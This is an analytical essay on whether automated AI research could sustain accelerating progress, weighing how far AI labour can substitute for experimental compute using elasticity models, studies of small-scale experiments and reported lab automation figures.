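Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, ask how much research effort rises when AI systems become slightly more capable. They don't assume a particular function for research effort because they doubt that anyone knows its form. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI models' abilities, raised research effort by 15 per cent. A rough estimate for the period since February 2025 is 9 per cent. It uses a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's engineers, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high.

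Experimental compute is a possible bottleneck in their model. If it strongly complements AI capabilities, this response weakens as capabilities improve, and it weakens faster when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is lower. Suppose one per cent more labour now adds 0.5 per cent to research effort. After labour has grown a hundredfold, one per cent more adds 0.28 per cent at σ = 0.83, 0.12 per cent at σ = 0.7 and 0.01 per cent at σ = 0.5. Crossing the 15 per cent threshold would therefore not guarantee that progress kept accelerating.

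Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and list no other estimate of substitution between labour and experimental compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) had already argued that targeted experiments were the best way forward. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. Laboratories could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, which would be cheaper still.

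Questions about doubling labour would reveal little about the ceiling, because doubling has almost the same effect at σ = 0.83 as at σ = 1. With γ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour would multiply research effort by 2 at σ = 0.5, by 6 at σ = 0.83 and by 10 at σ = 1. These effects are much easier to tell apart, but few managers have experienced such an increase. An experiment with AI labour could test its effect directly.

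The length of the experiment would matter too. A team that received extra AI workers for a week would mostly use its existing methods, so the result would be close to σ. Measuring σ_L would require giving teams a fixed allocation for long enough to develop new methods.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run an experiment that provides partial evidence on labour-compute substitution. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiment varied how much AI agents could spend on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human labour continued to yield returns. The agents' budget covered both their own inference and the chips for their experiments, so the result shows diminishing returns to the two together. It does not show whether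 the agents were short of compute or of good ideas.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to research with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite findings by Gundlach and others (2025) that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If good algorithms inherently need large training runs, discovering more of them will eventually stop helping a laboratory whose compute is fixed. But researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because compute was growing. In that case, the growth in compute induced technology biased towards compute, as the theory of weak equilibrium bias predicts.

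Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory with fixed compute might develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Rapid self-improvement could still be possible, but only if research changed direction in this way. Data from a decade of rapidly growing compute provide little evidence of how easily that change would happen.

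## Conditions for a higher long-run elasticity in AI research

According to the theory, labour can replace compute more easily in the long run than in the short run only if laboratories can find research methods that take more thought and less computation. How far σ_L exceeds σ cannot be inferred from laboratories' past spending.

A laboratory could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, or choose its experiments more carefully. Both methods augment research compute, K. It could also derive more results from theory, which moves work from compute to cognitive labour, L.

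No published work seems to derive σ_L from such a menu. Cunningham and colleagues come closest in an appendix on research with fixed compute, but they describe the change of direction only in words. Applying Acemoglu's formulas to AI research in this way is therefore new and untested, as are the resulting figures.

### Making the extrapolation factor a choice

Whitfill and Wu count frontier experiments as x·K/K_train, where K_train is training compute and x is a fixed extrapolation factor. Keeping x fixed would be right if, for instance, AI systems extrapolated no better than people do. But a laboratory can use labour to raise x. Researchers can train models of several small sizes, fit a curve to the results and check how much of the pattern is noise.

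Let a be the productivity of labour in the rest of the laboratory's research once it has paid for this extra care. Research effort is then

F(x·K/K_train, a·L).

Since x multiplies K, it acts as a compute-augmenting technology. The laboratory chooses from a menu of pairs of x and a. When labour becomes more plentiful and σ is below one, the laboratory chooses a higher x and a lower a.

The table below applies the earlier simple menu for A_K and A_L to x and a, so that x^(1+δ) + a^(1+δ) = 2, or x·a = 1 at δ = −1. Compute stays fixed, σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weights. The table reports research effort as a multiple of its starting level.

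| Methods | Smallest useful experiment, relative to today's | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% | 2.0 | 2 |
| δ = 1 | 71% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| δ = 0 | 50% | 3.8 | 4 |
| δ = −0.5 | 25% | 6.0 | 8 |
| δ = −1 | no minimum | 32 | none |

These figures assume that the laboratory chooses among known methods but does not discover better ones, and that frontier training runs stay the same size. They also assume that a given x reduces labour's productivity by the same fraction, however much labour there is.

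The assumption about labour's productivity may be too strict. Extrapolating from a small experiment might instead take a certain number of hours. Suppose each experiment 1/x of the usual size needs (x − 1/x)/2 extra units of labour, and the laboratory starts with one unit each of labour and compute. At first it gains nothing by changing the size of its experiments. With 1,000 times the labour, it would shrink them to 1/39 of the usual size and produce 67 times as much research. As labour grows further, output approaches 2√(2KL), a Cobb-Douglas function, so σ_L approaches one and output has no ceiling.

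In this second case, researchers can always make experiments smaller by using more labour, though each reduction takes a large but finite amount. The ceiling returns once experiments are so small that researchers would learn nothing from smaller ones.

### Do laboratories save compute when it is scarce?

Most of the evidence comes from years in which compute was becoming more plentiful. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations that the developers of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. Among innovations that took significant computation to develop, the computation used grew 2.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, so the computing cost of developing each innovation nearly doubled annually.

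Weak equilibrium bias would predict this trend if abundant compute led researchers towards methods that use it. But larger budgets or harder problems would also produce the trend, and neither explanation shows what researchers would do if compute stopped growing.

Barnett expects that they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of innovation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise predicts that a plateau in hardware or data would shift research towards advances that work at any scale.

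The response probably also depends on how long a laboratory expects the scarcity to last. A laboratory that will have ten times as many chips next year has good reason to develop methods that suit them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers with little compute have no incentive to discover algorithms that work only at large scale, and could not test them. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that has ordered plenty of compute has less incentive to discover algorithms for small training runs.

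### How small can an experiment be?

Small experiments work best for choosing training data. Smith, Koh and Dodge (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 collections of text. When they compared two collections using models with 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), the collection that gave better results was also better at one billion parameters about 80 per cent of the time. With more sensitive measures of performance, they could predict several benchmarks with over 80 per cent accuracy using 0.01 per cent of the compute. For this decision x is about 10,000, if the laboratory accepts up to one wrong answer in five.

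*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) also found that changing the training data generally affects the predictions of small and large models in similar ways.

More careful methods can make small experiments more reliable. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that data teams usually train every small model with the same settings. But the best learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the model, depends on the data, and a slight change in the rate could reverse a comparison between two datasets. They therefore trained the small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 ways of preparing data, the correlation between a small model's rankings and those from a carefully tuned billion-parameter model rose above 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

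This is close to what a choice of x requires, because a better procedure got more information out of runs of the same size. But Wang and colleagues needed compute for many runs of the larger models to establish that the procedure worked, and those models were still far smaller than frontier ones.

Results for algorithms are less encouraging. Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. The fastest were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A laboratory that tested only the smaller models would have greatly overestimated the savings for the larger ones. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) contends that the gains from this family of optimisers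 do persist in larger models if researchers transfer the training settings properly. If so, part of the problem was again how researchers ran the experiments rather than the size of the experiments.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that scale matters. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Two changes whose benefits grow with scale made up 88 per cent of the total gain they reconstructed, measured in logarithms. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the type behind current language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

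Researchers do not necessarily need large experiments to discover an advance that pays off mainly at large scale. Using models with fewer than 30 million parameters, Gundlach and colleagues found that Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one, so the growing advantage was visible even in tiny models. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on a single machine with eight chips.

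Extrapolating from small models can be unreliable. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used smaller models to derive a rule for balancing model size and data. The rule gave too little weight to data, and later researchers attributed the error partly to the small size of the experiments. The same method of fitting a curve to small models and extending it worked for Transformers, but researchers could not have known from the small experiments alone which of the two extrapolations to trust.

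Barnett finds that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible with no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, often because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across machines, used far fewer operations in total than FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a Transformer, but researchers tested it on hardware with about 20 times the capacity. A laboratory may therefore need a minimum number of chips even for an experiment that takes only minutes.

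Barnett counted only the compute used in published papers that introduced an innovation, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. Half is therefore probably too high for a laboratory that must find out for itself which ideas work. On the other hand, the researchers had little reason to save compute, so many could probably have managed with less.

Other savings have hard limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run on chips. If these programs already run at 50 per cent of the chips' maximum speed, no amount of labour can more than double their speed.

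### Does the minimum rise with the frontier?

Suppose the size of the smallest useful experiment grows in proportion to K_train^θ, where K_train is the compute used in a frontier run. If θ is one, the smallest useful experiment is always the same fraction of a frontier run, such as one thousandth, so larger frontier runs make every experiment require more compute. The size of the smallest useful experiment stays fixed if θ is zero.

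Two trends give a rough idea of θ. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training budgets for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and in Barnett's data computation per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year. These rates imply a θ of about 0.66, which means that computation per innovation rises about 4.5-fold when training budgets rise tenfold. The statistical uncertainty in Barnett's estimate alone would allow values from 0.44 to 0.86.

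These figures describe what researchers used, which may be more than they needed, because researchers run larger experiments when they can afford them. The true θ could therefore be lower. It could also be higher for innovations that laboratories keep secret, because the experiments behind them may be closer to frontier size.

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips cannot keep enlarging its training runs, so a positive θ would matter less to it. It could still run into a different limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capabilities equal

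min(A, T)·T,

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capabilities from 10 to 100, but any further improvement in A does nothing until T grows. Cheaper experiments would not help in that case, because the laboratory could not use what it discovered. Cunningham and colleagues do not claim that AI research works this way.

### Time to change methods

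With σ at 0.5 and fixed methods, ten times the labour raises research effort 1.8-fold, which is 91 per cent of the 2-fold limit that no amount of labour can exceed. If a laboratory gained that much AI labour in a month but took a year to change its methods, further labour would add almost nothing to research effort for most of the year.

No published study seems to measure how long such a change takes, but the correction of the 2020 rule suggests it can be slow. Hoffmann and colleagues published a better balance between model size and data in 2022, and other researchers were still explaining the original error in 2024. Each step required training many models, so faster thinking would have shortened only part of the delay. By contrast, the procedure from Wang and colleagues changes one setting and could be adopted the same day.

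Laboratories may also find it hard to save time by stopping experiments early. Ma found that the ranking of two optimisers can flip during training because the learning rate falls. If there were enough chips, more AI workers could run many such comparisons in parallel, but they could not make any one of them finish sooner.

### Who chooses the methods

Strong bias means that an input's price ends up higher after its supply grows. It cannot arise within a laboratory that chooses its compute, labour and methods together.

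A larger supply of chips could raise their price across the field if many laboratories use published methods and buy the same chips, so that none of them controls the technology they all depend on. Suppose the supply grows and researchers respond by publishing methods that work best in large training runs. Every laboratory then gets more out of each chip, and their bids could raise the price above its old level. This would require returns that increase when chips and methods improve together. Evidence that some algorithms become more valuable with scale suggests such returns are possible, but does not establish that they exist.

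Falling prices for computation do not rule out strong bias either, because Acemoglu's theorem concerns only the effect of a larger supply, and chips have also become cheaper to make for a given speed. The chip market could contribute to strong bias. Whitfill and Wu note that Nvidia holds a huge share of the market, and a supplier that designs chips for the most common research methods resembles the monopolist in Acemoglu's model.

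However, the extent to which laboratories share methods is changing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes that better algorithms benefit all developers, but acknowledges that leading companies may keep discoveries secret. Some improvements may also work only with one company's combination of models, hardware and software. The more methods stay within one company, the more each laboratory resembles the single decision-maker of the Le Chatelier principle. Secrecy also means that each laboratory has to pay for its own compute-saving methods, whereas with open publication it might wait for others to find them.

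### When the share of bottleneck tasks shrinks

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows that research can escape a bottleneck even if tasks remain complements. Its bottleneck is human labour. AI systems can do a share α of research tasks, and a fixed number of people, H, must do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort cannot exceed

H/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

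where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below one. As AI systems learn to do more tasks, people can concentrate on fewer, and the ceiling rises. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, halving the human-only share raises the ceiling almost sixfold. The share never has to reach zero.

Progress accelerates on its own only if the ceiling and the supply of AI labour both grow fast enough. Suppose a one per cent improvement in AI technology raises the output of AI workers per chip by η per cent and shrinks the human-only share by μ per cent. Let β measure how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and let λ allow for duplicated work. The conditions are

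λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

Tadepalli calls the condition on η the efficiency condition and the one on μ the capability condition. Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. If AI workers become more efficient but cannot take over new tasks, the remaining human tasks hold research back. If they can do more tasks but do not become more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover the extra work.

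Tadepalli estimates each of the two conditions by dividing its left side by its right side, so a ratio above one satisfies the condition. The efficiency ratio compares growth in efficiency with growth in research inputs. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Given how task lengths vary in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work.

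| Condition | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the inputs across ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, whereas knowing σ would remove only 2 per cent.

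In this model, σ applies only to substitution between tasks, so we can't conclude from it that substitution between labour and compute hardly matters. Tadepalli points out that compute for experiments "appears nowhere in the model".

One can transpose the capability condition to experiments. Let q be the share of research tasks that require large experiments, and suppose that AI labour is abundant for everything else. With experimental compute fixed at K, research effort cannot exceed K/q^(1/(1−σ)). If a one per cent improvement in technology shrinks q by κ per cent, the ceiling rises fast enough when

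λκ > (1 − σ)β.

This is an adaptation of Tadepalli's condition and not a result from his paper. It would have to hold alongside the other two.

With Tadepalli's figures for σ and the growth of research inputs, q would have to shrink by more than 28 per cent a year, or by more than 58 per cent if tasks were perfect complements. A slower decline would be enough if better algorithms also let the same chips do more in each large experiment.

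Nobody has measured q. METR's time horizon can't stand in for it, because it measures how long a task takes people, not how much computation the task needs. A laboratory could measure q by recording the largest experiment it needed before adopting each change to its models. Barnett's data show no sign that q has been shrinking, but they come from a period when laboratories had little reason to reduce it. If some tasks will always need large experiments, q cannot fall below the share of those tasks, and the ceiling stops rising once q reaches that share.

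### AI workers need chips too

The supply of cognitive labour is already growing quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. As Tadepalli describes, the company divided this work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

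Cunningham and colleagues cite other Anthropic figures. The amount of code each engineer added per day to the company's products and tools rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When the company compared AI and human decisions about the next step in a research project, its Mythos Preview model did better than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.

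The comparison of decisions is the most relevant to compute use, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. More code could just as easily increase the demand for experiments. None of these figures measures how much compute AI workers have saved.

In most models of a labour shortage or surplus, extra workers come from outside, but AI workers run on chips that a laboratory could otherwise use for experiments. The table shows how a laboratory with one unit of chips and one unit of human labour would divide its chips between AI workers and experiments as AI workers become more efficient. The laboratory's methods are fixed and its inputs have equal weights.

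| Labour from one unit of chips | Chips for AI workers, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Chips for AI workers, σ = 2 | Research effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 16% | 1.3 | 90% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 8% | 1.7 | 99% | 25.5 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 1.9 | 99.9% | 250.5 |

At σ = 0.5, the laboratory gives at most 17 per cent of its chips to AI workers. Once those workers are about six times as productive per chip as at the start, the laboratory starts moving chips back to experiments, because it already has more labour than it can use well. At σ = 2, it moves nearly all its chips to AI workers.

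This suggests that figures laboratories already collect could be used to tell the two cases apart. The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference fits both cases, because the share started so low. If the share keeps rising as AI workers become much more efficient, labour is probably replacing experiments, but if it levels off and then falls, experiments are probably the bottleneck. The total number of chips also matters, so the test would work best at a laboratory whose stock of chips was growing slowly.

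### Why the elasticity could stay low

A laboratory has to check that the results of its small experiments hold at larger scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) reports that developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from training runs with a thousandth of the compute. It adds that researchers can only find out whether such a prediction is valid by running larger experiments. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points to benchmarks on which small models do no better than guessing and only models trained with a lot of compute succeed. A laboratory could not use small experiments to test an idea meant to improve results on those benchmarks.

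Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas at a tenth of frontier size and then confirms the best one in a full frontier run. Each idea it adopts uses as much compute as 11 frontier runs. If extra labour lets the laboratory do the early tests at a thousandth of frontier size, that figure falls to 1.1 and research becomes ten times as productive. After that, even early tests that used no compute would raise productivity by only another 10 per cent. An economist who estimated the elasticity during the first improvement would find that labour replaced compute easily, although hardly any further substitution was possible.

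The laboratory could confirm ten ideas in one frontier run, reducing the cost per idea to 0.2. But improvements interfere with one another. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of changes separately and expected a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency from combining them. The actual gain was 7.9-fold. When a combined run falls short of expectations, researchers need more runs to find out which ideas caused the shortfall.

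Better research may also lead to methods that need more compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* found that the most important past advances tended to depend on large amounts of compute. When tested in a small model, these advances made no difference or slightly reduced performance. If the best remaining ideas are of the same kind, a laboratory that develops them will gain more from extra chips than before. The new methods would still raise its output, but they would not make compute easier to replace.

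Laboratories have already made some of the easiest savings in compute. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, each of which a laboratory can do only once. Choosing data with 0.01 per cent of the compute is similar, because using even less would free almost no more. As labour replaces compute in tasks where small experiments work well, more of the remaining compute goes to tasks where they do not. The menu curvature would then rise as the laboratory moves along its menu, and σ_L would fall back towards σ.
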